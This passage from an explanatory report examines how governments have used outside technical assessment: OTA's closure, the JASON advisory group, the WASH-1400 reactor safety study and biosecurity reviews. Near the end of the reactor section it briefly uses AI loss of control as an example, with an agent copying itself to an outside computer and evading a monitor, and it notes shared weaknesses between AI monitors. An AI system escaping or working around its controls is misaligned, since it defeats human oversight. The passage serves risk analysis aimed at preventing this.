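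Some former staff blame the missile defence studies. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, said that it "got into trouble in part because of the very high visibility work" on subjects like Star Wars, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Senator Jesse Helms had called OTA's SDI work "pernicious and distorted" in 1988, and Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker in 1995, reportedly despised the office. The critics' strongest argument was about procedure. Heritage's complaints about balance applied particularly to papers that the board had neither requested nor reviewed, and Democrats had controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995.

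Resentment over missile defence probably made some leaders more willing to close the office, but it does not explain why others did not stop them. The last missile defence report came out seven years before the closure, and Heritage itself had called OTA's quality controls as careful as those of comparable agencies. Two prominent conservatives, Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Henry Hyde, defended its work in 1995. Representative Ron Packard, who led the effort to close it, told the House that OTA had "good, solid professionals".

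Critics had long complained that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee from 1995, said that reports too often arrived after Congress had decided. A two-year study may not be finished until after the Congress that requested it has ended. But OTA could also work faster, as the polygraph review showed, and its staff gave briefings and testimony while longer studies continued. Earlier critics had even objected that it produced too many short analyses. Members had tolerated its pace for two decades, so slowness alone doesn't explain why they closed it in 1995.

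Packard mainly argued that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies, naming the Congressional Research Service and GAO (then the General Accounting Office). Grassley answered that only 4 percent of GAO's staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, compared with 58 percent of OTA's. Later events mostly supported Grassley. Congress used the National Academies more after the closure, but soon returned to earlier levels. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002 and had published only 16 by April 2020. If other agencies had already been doing OTA's work, Congress would not have had to spend so long building a replacement.

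The small number of members who depended on OTA explains more about its closure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that too few members ever used the office, and the rules on requests help explain this, since they favored committee chairs. When the majority changed in January 1995, the chairs who had been OTA's main clients lost their positions, and the House did not even appoint members to OTA's board in that Congress. The federation is campaigning for a new office, so it has some interest in blaming a problem that better design could fix, but the voting and the timing are consistent with its argument. Most likely, the drive for cuts put OTA at risk, old suspicions of bias weakened its support among the new leaders, and hardly anyone needed it enough to save it. It seems doubtful that a less neutral office could have survived with one party's backing, as Cato Unbound suggests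 it might have, because the party most likely to back it had just lost both chambers.

### What replaced it

Congress first gave GAO up to $500,000 for a pilot study, which produced a 2002 report on biometric identification at borders. In 2019 GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. By September 2025 the team had published close to 40 technology assessments, along with two-page explainers on topics such as AI agents. Its chief scientist said it could meet almost any congressional need in science and technology. The team is faster and better established than its critics in 1995 might have expected. But it has no bipartisan board of members of Congress, and it depends on the budget of a larger agency with other duties.

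That dependence became a problem in 2025, when the House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2026* proposed $415.4 million for GAO, a cut of nearly half. GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that a cut that large would force the agency to reduce its investment in science and technology.

Congress has also studied whether it needs a separate office. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises on government management, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a small office for a congressional science adviser. It also found gaps in shorter reports, informal consultation and the early detection of new technologies. The academy said it had not evaluated whether to revive OTA, because Congress had already spent years building up GAO, but people sometimes cite the report as a verdict against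 revival. The research service had commissioned the report at Congress's direction and stood to gain from its advice. Representative Mark Takano (2024) told appropriators that Congress had since given the existing agencies more money but had not created the adviser's office.

Supporters of reviving OTA have asked for much less than it used to cost. The House approved $6 million for fiscal year 2020, but the final law left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount for 2026, but they were also unsuccessful. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) lists GAO among the bodies that the 2026 appropriations bill funds, but not OTA.

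The latest attempt has slightly broader support. On 29 October 2026 Takano, three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, introduced a bill to re-establish OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. They give AI as one of the main reasons in their announcement, Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists from universities and industry for up to a year, according to Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (2026). Quick answers might give more members a reason to use it, although nobody could have done the 1988 missile defence study in two weeks. Scientists borrowed from industry would also bring conflicts of interest. The bill specifies no funding, and it will lapse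 unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

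## How does the JASON group work, and what keeps it independent?

JASON is a standing group of mostly academic scientists that advises many agencies. When its main sponsor dropped it in 2019, another agency kept it going. The Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, served only Congress and closed when too few members felt they needed it. JASON began in the summer of 1960, when the Defense Department paid physicists to work on technical problems arising from the rivalry with the Soviet Union, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). It now has about 70 members, many of them from other sciences.

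### How a study gets done

A non-profit organization manages JASON's business affairs. For many years this has been MITRE, under an umbrella contract with the Pentagon. Any government agency can commission a study by opening a task order under that contract, as Aftergood reported in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019). The managing organization writes the proposals, hosts at least four meetings a year and coordinates the final report for each sponsor. It also manages members' security clearances, which go up to the most restricted military and intelligence programmes, and keeps a secure facility where they can work, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026).

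The members do most of the work in a summer session, so a sponsor can often have an answer within the year. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* puts the usual output at 10 to 15 studies a year. Levinson calculated in *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* that spending averaged $6.6 million a year from fiscal year 2014. That works out to roughly $440,000 to $660,000 a study, well below the $1.8 million limit on the smaller of the two RAND orders described earlier.

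Members can decline a question and occasionally set their own. In 2020, they chose to study how universities could safely reopen laboratories during the COVID-19 pandemic.

JASON members can also tell a sponsor that its question can't be answered yet or that its worry is unfounded. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* lists examples of both. One sponsor asked how to change sonar signals so that naval exercises would stop driving whales ashore. The members replied that this was impossible because nobody knew enough about how the sonar harmed the animals. In 2008 intelligence officials asked whether high-frequency gravitational waves mattered for national security. The members found that the proposed applications were "fundamentally wrong" and that there could be no threat. A consulting firm might have proposed a research programme in either case, but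 professors with university salaries need follow-on work less, which probably makes blunt answers easier.

The members also choose who joins. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) argues that this stops officials from skewing a study by appointing political allies, as it says the first Trump administration had done with another Pentagon advisory board. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which then oversaw JASON, tried to choose new members. JASON refused, and DARPA cut ties with the group. After some weeks without a sponsor, JASON signed a contract with the Pentagon directorate that supervises DARPA, according to the Nautilus Institute, a research organization that studies nuclear policy.

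### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam, the sensor barrier and the test ban

The best-known JASON study, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967), examined what would happen if the United States used small nuclear weapons on the battlefield in Vietnam. Four men spent a combined three months of working time on it. They left out attacks on cities and industry because they wanted to keep to technical military analysis and avoid political and moral judgements.

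Much of their work was checking other people's models. War games at RAND and another research contractor had made the weapons look effective. Dyson and colleagues noticed that the campaigns in the games were short, with large forces fighting intense battles within a few days, which made the forces easy targets. They estimated that in a longer war the enemy would retreat into the forest and the fighting would end in stalemate. Finding the enemy was the main difficulty. In one army exercise, a reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties and found none of its targets.

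Where data were missing, "Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" used rough calculations and labelled them as such. Nuclear blasts could block jungle trails by knocking down trees. But on the paper's guess that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day, 50,000 men could reopen a substantial share of the trails in a month or two. Further strikes would then achieve little, since "a tree can only be blown down once." The paper also considered a nuclear attack on American forces, which were crowded into 14 bases. A coordinated strike with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons would essentially destroy their ability to fight. The paper concluded that nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage if it alone used them, and would do it serious military harm if the enemy replied in kind.

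The study's origins are known mainly from people's recollections. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest in the spring of 1966 that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time", and Dyson and the study's three other authors were appalled. Other officials recalled talk of using nuclear weapons to block mountain passes into Laos. Seymour Deitchman, recalling that summer in *An Insider's Account*, warned that he could not guarantee the accuracy of his memories after nearly 40 years.

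The document gives a less dramatic reason for the work: military experts and the public already widely agreed that nuclear weapons would bring no advantage that outweighed the political damage, but this opinion rested on intuition. The analysis supported it. The study may therefore have given officials better arguments for a choice they would have made anyway, so it is hard to credit it with preventing a nuclear attack.

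In the same summer of 1966, scientists proposed a barrier of mines and hidden sensors that would detect people and trucks moving south and direct aircraft to them. This proposal had a much clearer effect on policy. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara took it up that September, and the military later ran an electronic version along the supply routes through Laos. The Pentagon Papers, the Pentagon's internal history of the war leaked in 1971, record the proposal and McNamara's interest in it. Officials acted directly on the study, but that does not make the advice good. Supplies continued to reach the south, and how much the sensors achieved remains in dispute.

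A 1995 JASON study concluded that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions, even under the proposed Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. Defense One credits this finding with helping to bring the treaty about. The timing suggests the study had some influence, since officials were then arguing over whether the ban should permit very small explosions. In August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a zero-yield ban, which permits none.

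Clinton's announcement, however, relied on assurances from the energy secretary and the directors of the weapons laboratories. JASON's study probably made those assurances easier to give and to believe, because the laboratories had their own interest in testing. It is less clear that Clinton would have decided differently without the study. The treaty opened for signature in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

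### The 2017 report on artificial intelligence

Physicists founded JASON, so nuclear weapons were a natural subject for it. Artificial intelligence was outside its original field, and so a harder test of whether it could choose the right people for a study. In January 2017, JASON published *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, which the Pentagon's research and engineering office had sponsored to help decide where to invest.

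JASON distinguished AI, which it described as aimed at specific tasks, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which seeks machines that can do anything a human can. It considered AGI a small research area whose fame among futurists and the public was out of proportion to its success. It recommended that the Pentagon spend only modestly on AGI and put more into AI that assists people. It argued that fears of AI threatening humanity's existence came from dire predictions about AGI and did not match the directions in which research was advancing fastest. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quotes the group as calling such perceptions "uninformed".

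JASON issued the report in the group's name. Motherboard named one scientist listed on it, Richard Potember, but neither he nor MITRE answered its questions. Readers would have found it hard to tell how many of the authors had worked on machine learning. Academics gave most of the briefings, all of which were unclassified, and nobody briefed the group on the Pentagon's own AI programmes. Yet some of the most striking recent progress had come from companies, including Google's AlphaGo, which had beaten a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

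JASON's conclusion about AGI has held up poorly. The group attributed wins like AlphaGo's to deep learning, a method that trains large neural networks, and saw no breakthrough in general machine cognition. By 2026 developers had used much larger neural networks to build general-purpose models that write software, solve open problems in mathematics and work for hours on a task with little supervision. These abilities came from the mainstream research that JASON had classed as narrow, so counting the researchers and money in a field called AGI was a poor way to judge how soon they might arrive.

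The report's assessment is partly defensible. It said that AGI was not "currently" advancing rapidly, which was a reasonable description of the field that went by that name in 2017. It also defined AGI partly by the ability to set independent goals, and people still disagree about how far today's systems do that. But a statement about the present is of limited use to an official who wants to know what to prepare for.

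JASON's engineering warnings have held up much better. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the group wrote that AI research had not systematically addressed reliability or how easily someone could attack a system. It described deep neural networks as "almost unknowably intricate" and said they failed in ways that people had little intuition for. It was also unsure whether engineers could validate such systems at all, and considered this a potential obstacle to military use. Developers still lack dependable ways to validate them.

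Max Tegmark, a cosmologist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to work on dangers to humanity, told Motherboard that he agreed existential threats from AI were unlikely in the near term. Adding someone with his concerns to the panel might therefore not have changed the report's view of timing, though it might have changed the tone. The AI researchers in the 2016 survey that RAND later cited gave some credence to the fear of such threats, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fear was merely uninformed.

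The question put to the authors contributed to the problem. The Pentagon wanted advice on research spending, and they dealt with catastrophe only in passing. A sponsor that wants a judgement on a danger should ask for one directly and make sure that the briefers include both people who think the danger is real and people who are building the technology. Security clearances would not have solved this, because they give access to government files but not to a private company's.

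### The contract that holds the group together

JASON's control over its membership does not protect its funding. The five-year umbrella contract for its studies was due to expire on 31 March 2019, and the Pentagon had invited bids for the next one. On 28 March the Pentagon cancelled the competition, saying that it now needed only one study. That would have left other agencies with no contract through which to order studies of their own. A person familiar with the programme told Defense One that JASON could not operate on a single study, and MITRE began to wind down its support.

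The Pentagon said the change made economic sense. Any savings would have been tiny, since JASON cost a few million dollars a year and the department was requesting $104 billion for research and engineering. Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, speculated to Physics World that the group's disagreements with government policy had played a part. An official who described the contract to Aftergood said they did not know the reason for the change.

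JASON was rescued by a customer, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The NNSA was considering three studies related to the stockpile, and on 25 April its administrator, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, offered JASON an eight-month contract. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* puts its value at $5 million. By contrast, the Office of Technology Assessment had no client in 1995 with unfinished work and a budget to pay for it.

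JASON also had supporters in Congress. On 3 May members of both parties wrote that cancelling the contract could damage national security by depriving several agencies of "sober and sound advice", as Aftergood reported in *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (2019). The defence act of December 2019 then directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with the group. Congress wanted JASON's advice "on an ongoing basis", including on ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats", a description that would cover AI loss of control.

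The Pentagon requested no money for JASON in fiscal year 2021, so the House added $3 million for overheads. In January 2021 the Pentagon sought bids for the JASON contract from non-profits and FFRDCs, according to SAM Daily (2021), a listing of federal notices, and MITRE won it again. In March 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was raising the contract's spending limit, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026).

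That contract was due to expire on 27 August 2026. On 21 May the Pentagon published a notice asking which FFRDCs and university affiliated research centers would be interested in managing the group, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. It planned to limit bidding to these centers because of "the need for unbiased research". Such a notice does not commit the department to awarding a contract, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon then chose a new manager, extended MITRE's contract or let it lapse. Even if JASON's roughly 70 scientists judge independently, the group depends on one office to renew its contract.

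### What sponsors can do with the answer

The agency that commissions a study owns the final report, and this is the weakest part of the arrangement. Estimates of how much JASON publishes vary. The Federation of American Scientists' list describes about half the reports as unclassified, while its 2020 article put the majority under some restriction. Agencies can also withhold unclassified reports. The Agriculture Department refused to release one on estimating crop production, saying it was part of the government's internal deliberations. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, classified a 2018 report on satellite performance in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. The report had previously been unclassified, though for official use only.

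Secrecy serves a purpose when a report describes how to attack a military base, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the reasoning, so errors may last longer. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute first asked for the Vietnam study in 1984, as the institute recounts in *Essentially Annihilated*. The government released it in December 2003, more than 36 years after its publication.

Sponsors also have no general duty to answer a report, so an agency can shelve an unwelcome study without explaining why. After the 2017 AI study, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department read all of JASON's recommendations and considered them carefully. Aftergood told Motherboard that the reports were purely advisory but often influential. Both statements may be true, but outsiders have little way to check them. Confidentiality may encourage members to be frank, since a sponsor has less to fear from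 criticism that stays private, but it also makes the criticism easier to ignore.

Commissioners can ask JASON at the start for an unclassified report. The National Science Foundation did this in 2019, when it was worried that other countries were exploiting the openness of American research. It wanted a report that academics could read and discuss, and JASON delivered it that December.

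## What happened when reactor safety was assessed for the agency that promoted reactors?

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so it had a stake in how dangerous reactors were judged to be. It shelved one study of the danger, as JASON's sponsors can do with the studies they commission. It then paid for another, which its successor praised at first but partly disowned a little over three years later.

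### Consequences without probabilities

In 1957 Congress was considering the Price-Anderson bill, under which the government would cover part of the cost of a nuclear accident. Its atomic energy committee wanted to know how bad an accident could be, and Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government research centre, answered in a report known as WASH-740. If a reactor lost its cooling water, and the emergency cooling and the containment building both failed, 3,400 people might die and property damage might reach $7 billion. Brookhaven did not calculate how likely this was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) used a poll of experts to estimate the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody would ever know it exactly.

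Opponents of nuclear power cited the death toll, and refuting it became a priority for the AEC. In 1964 the committee asked for an update, and the results were worse because reactors had grown and contained more radioactive material. The AEC hired a contractor to estimate the missing probability of a major accident from operating records. The records were so short that the contractor could conclude only that there would be no more than one major accident in every 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 1,000 reactors could have two a year. A second method gave odds so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

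When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see it, the AEC refused but promised a new study that would include probabilities. The agency planned to use a few employees and about $200,000, but they made no progress. By early 1972, a court had ruled against the agency's environmental reviews, and critics were accusing it of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position on emergency cooling. It wanted an outsider to lead the study. That March, its technical adviser Stephen Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who warned that the results would lack precision. Hanauer also had doubts, writing, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

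### Terms, staff and cost

The AEC's written objectives, dated 4 August 1972, were modest. The team was to reach "some meaningful conclusions about the risks of nuclear accidents", and where knowledge was poor it was to give ranges and identify the outstanding problems. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, the team grew more confident and added more ambitious objectives, including a full estimate of the risk to the public and an independent check on the safety practices of industry and government. The AEC's chairman also told Congress that the study would help it decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, a purpose missing from the written objectives, as Hendrie (1979), a later chairman of the regulator, recalled in a statement to Congress.

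The work took three years, 60 people and about $4 million, although the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short official history, puts the cost at $3 million. Boeing and several national laboratories supplied specialists. Rasmussen reported directly to the AEC's commissioners, and the team said that it took no direction from them beyond its general charter. But most of the team worked at AEC headquarters, about ten were AEC employees, and one of those employees, Saul Levine, ran the project day to day. While on loan to the congressional committee earlier, Levine had suggested that it request such a study. In his statement, Hendrie called the study "in-house", which seems fair even though a professor led it.

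In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work and the study, and it published the final report that October.

### How the method works

American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 years in total, and none had melted down. The team therefore divided a meltdown into smaller failures that happen often enough to count.

An event tree works forwards from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe. The analyst asks whether the electric power stays on, then whether the emergency cooling works, then whether the containment building holds. Each answer splits the path in two. One path ends with a cooled core, another with a melted core and a release of radioactivity. To find how often an ending should occur, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the burst pipe by the probability of each later success or failure along that path. The team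 screened thousands of paths this way and found that a small number accounted for most of the risk.

Fault trees supply the probabilities for the event tree by working backwards from a failure to its causes. The report's example is the loss of electric power to the safety systems. These need alternating current to run and direct current for their controls, so losing either disables them. The analyst joins the two failures with an "or" gate and adds their probabilities. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, power fails about twice in 1,000. The alternating current can come from the public grid or from diesel generators on the site, so it is lost only if both fail. The analyst joins these failures with an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities. The tree continues down to failures of pumps and valves and to human mistakes for which there are records, many of them kept by ordinary power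 stations and chemical plants.

Those records were rough, and most of the failure rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100. A computer sampled values from each rate's range to show how uncertain the combined result was. The team then estimated deaths and damage for 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive release, weather and population.

Multiplying failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps and each fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flooded room. Both pumps then fail together about once in 1,000 demands (a tenth of one in 100, since independent failures add very little), which is ten times as often as multiplication suggests. Adding a third pump in the same room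 would lower the multiplied estimate to one in a million but would hardly change the rate of failures from the shared cause.

In March 1975, while the team was finishing its report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The builders had broken the rules on keeping the systems' cables apart. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves and had only a pump designed for another purpose to replace the reactor's water, but they repaired the valves in time.

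### The figures and the meteorites

The team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or once in 200 years among the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. Most meltdowns would probably kill nobody outside the plant. The report's worst accident would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, close to Brookhaven's figure, but this time the team gave a probability, about one in a billion per reactor per year.

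The report's executive summary compared these risks with more familiar ones. Some of its estimates for the United States were as follows.

| Type of event | At least 100 deaths | At least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | Once in 7 years | Once in 200 years |
| Earthquake | Once in 20 years | Once in 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |
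| Accident at any of 100 reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |

The comparison with meteorites became the best-known result. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, writes that the summary rated harm from a reactor as less likely than being hit by a meteorite, but the summary rated the two as equally likely for these large accidents.

The comparison with meteorites counted only people who would die soon after an accident, but many of a reactor accident's victims would die of cancer years later. For an accident with odds of one in a million per reactor per year, the team's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, which probably adds up to thousands of cases. A footnote explained that early deaths gave a consistent comparison, and the summary discussed cancers several pages later,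 but a reader who looked only at the charts would have seen only the early deaths.

### The objections

The team circulated a draft in 1974 and received about 90 letters of comment. A study group of the American Physical Society, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, objected that the draft greatly underestimated delayed cancer deaths because it neglected people's long exposure to contaminated ground. Several reviewers asked the team to label the deaths in its summary charts as "early fatalities", but the team didn't change the label.

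The NRC published the final version and called it "a soundly based and impressive work" in a press release. Two months later Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act. The report's influence on that decision is hard to determine, but legislators had access to the reassuring summary well before any official correction.

The most detailed attack was *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. It argued that the team had probably underestimated both the likelihood and the consequences of accidents. The union had also obtained internal memos about quality control, the checks that builders follow the design. In these, a member of the team wrote that it could either look only for evidence that the checks worked or examine the defects that inspectors had found. The writer preferred the second approach, but expected it to show that the AEC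 had caught and resolved every major defect. The union also alleged that the team had suppressed an entire section on quality control. The memos suggest that at least some of the team felt a need to reassure, but they do not show that anyone altered the numbers.

### The Lewis review

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee that oversaw the NRC, wrote to the agency about the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study and people who had not been involved. One worked for the electricity industry's research institute and another, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, was sceptical of the study's claims. Lewis thanked the commissioners for never trying to influence the group.

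The review took about a year. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the study an honest effort and judged its method sound. They could not say whether the study's estimate of the chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that its team had understated the uncertainty by putting it at a factor of five either way. Lewis said on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

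The estimate for control rods shows how the team came to understate common-cause failure. The team made two guesses at how often three neighbouring rods would fail together. If the rods failed independently, the answer was one in a trillion. If one rod failure in a hundred affected all three, it was one in a million. The team took the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, and got one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million. The choice of average changed the answer by a factor of about 500, and the data gave no reason to prefer either one. The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind".

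The reviewers made a similar complaint about the team's analysis of Browns Ferry. The last four relief valves failed because they had run out of compressed air, but the team treated the failure as a matter of chance and calculated a 63 percent probability that the valves would have failed sooner. The reviewers pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that goes 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next.

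Some of the errors made reactors look more dangerous. The team smoothed its results by adding a tenth of the probability of each size of release to the neighbouring sizes, which raised the estimated risk. It also gave operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had done at Browns Ferry. The industry's research institute thought the study had probably exaggerated the danger. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, if the figures were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. Mistakes in both directions suggest that the team was not simply producing the answer its sponsor wanted.

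The sponsor's interest is easier to see in the summary, which Lewis and colleagues called "a poor description of the contents of the report". The summary gave too little space to the uncertainties and the full consequences of an accident, and its tone was soothing. They thought the NRC should have published any comparison with other risks separately. Checking the summary against the full report was difficult because the report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and readers had to follow references from one appendix to another. The reviewers considered this a major failing because outside experts could not check calculations they couldn't follow.

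### Withdrawal, accident and revival

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the study, and not to distribute the summary again without the review.

Hendrie also said that the NRC supported wider use of the method, now called probabilistic risk assessment, where the data were good enough. The staff seem to have paid more attention to the criticism. According to the NRC, one official recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". The agency's history describes the method as dead at that point.

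Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its main water pumps stopped, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The containment building held and little radioactivity escaped. The accident combined a routine disturbance, a small leak and human error, all of which Rasmussen's team had named as important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

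The study's headline estimate was one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. This implied a chance of about one in 50 of a meltdown in the first 400 or so reactor-years, the period in which the accident happened. A single accident cannot prove the estimate wrong, but it is a reason to doubt that the estimate was too pessimistic. The study's ranking of dangers proved more useful than its overall estimate, as the reviewers had suggested it would.

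Wellock writes that the study regained its credibility and is now remembered as the founding document of its field. In 1989 the NRC issued a draft successor covering five plants. This time it commissioned a peer review because, it said, the results would affect its policy on severe accidents. The method now has a major role in American reactor regulation, alongside engineers' judgement, according to the NRC's public guide. It still has critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, which objected that later plant studies assumed that ageing did no damage, that pressure vessels could not fail and that workers made fewer mistakes than the records showed.

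### Without failure data

Engineers can use the trees even without numbers to put in them, as Lewis and colleagues recommended for cases with poor data. The analyst maps how an accident could unfold, sets upper and lower limits on the probabilities where possible, and states what is unknown. For AI loss of control, an event tree might start with an agent copying itself to an outside computer, then ask whether a monitor detects it, whether staff respond and whether they can find the copy. The search for common causes also applies to AI. If a company uses one AI model to monitor another and trained both on similar data, the same weakness could cause both to fail, so the company should not multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.

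The calculation of overall risk carries over less well to AI, because assessors have no equivalent of the failure rates for pumps and valves that Rasmussen's team could borrow from other industries. Expert judgement can fill some gaps. The reviewers accepted it for individual steps that engineers knew well, comparing it to racetrack odds, which match the results closely over time. They were much more wary of it where nobody had any experience, which matters for deciding whether an AI assessment should give probabilities at all.

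Deliberate acts are also hard to predict. The team left sabotage out of its estimates because it found no convincing way to calculate the probability. A person spreading a pathogen, or an AI system working around its controls, may choose a path that the analyst has dismissed as unlikely.

The team's search was also easier because a large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel, so analysts could start from that event and work backwards. They still could not prove that they had found every path, and the reviewers were not convinced that the team was right to dismiss fires and earthquakes as minor risks. Nobody has identified a similar event that must precede every AI loss of control.

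## What did outside assessments of biological risks change?

Assessors of biological risks have much poorer accident records than Rasmussen's team had, and they must also consider deliberate misuse. Outsiders have nonetheless advised the US government on these dangers for more than twenty years. Their advice has led to a permanent advisory board, helped shape rules on risky research, and delayed the construction of a laboratory in Kansas.

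### The Fink report and its seven experiments

After the attacks of 2001, Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired an Academies committee on how to keep biotechnology from helping terrorists without hindering research. Private foundations paid for the study, and no agency had asked for it.

The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) named seven types of "experiments of concern", such as work that would make an infectious agent more lethal or vaccines ineffective. It recommended that local biosafety committees, which already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 American institutions, approve such work in advance. Under its proposals, a new national board would advise on the harder questions, and scientific journals would continue to police themselves.

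The government soon adopted the idea of a board. The Department of Health and Human Services chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in March 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*. The transcript of the board's first meeting, NSABB (2005), shows that its members took their oaths on 30 June 2005.

Compulsory review of experiments took much longer. In 2011 scientists announced that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals. They had already finished the work, so the board could advise only on whether to publish it. It first recommended withholding some details, then changed its mind in 2012 after seeing revised papers. The government issued its first policy on such research that year and released two more documents in February 2013. In *Regulating Dangerous Research*, Yandell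 links the 2013 documents to the bird flu controversy. Fink's committee had proposed advance review, but the government acted on the idea only eight years later, after a public scare.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, a teaching guide, calls the Fink report the most influential document on biosecurity since 2001. That seems fair if influence includes shaping how officials define the problem. Like the Fink report, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes that make an experiment dangerous, still including greater harmfulness, weaker vaccines and resistance to treatment.

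### The gain-of-function review

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. Researchers do this work to learn how diseases might evolve and to prepare vaccines. Recent safety lapses at federal laboratories had added to the alarm about the bird flu experiments. The administration asked NSABB to recommend a funding policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal sponsor of medical research, hired Gryphon Scientific, a small Maryland consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* puts the contract at $1.1 million.

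The board approved a framework for the assessment in May 2015, and Gryphon presented its work plan in June. From July to November, a working group of the board received updates and some preliminary results, according to NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies*. Gryphon's report, dated 8 December, was 1,001 pages long.

Gryphon assessed accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits separately. It quantified the accident risk but only partly quantified the risk of misuse, which covered attacks on laboratories and the use of published findings to cause harm. It also examined whether other kinds of research could provide the same benefits.

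Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, who led the study, told the board that its purpose was to measure the change in risk when scientists work with a modified strain instead of an unmodified one. The arithmetic shows why this is attractive when data are poor. The risk from accidents is roughly

accident rate × chance that an accident starts an outbreak × harm from the outbreak.

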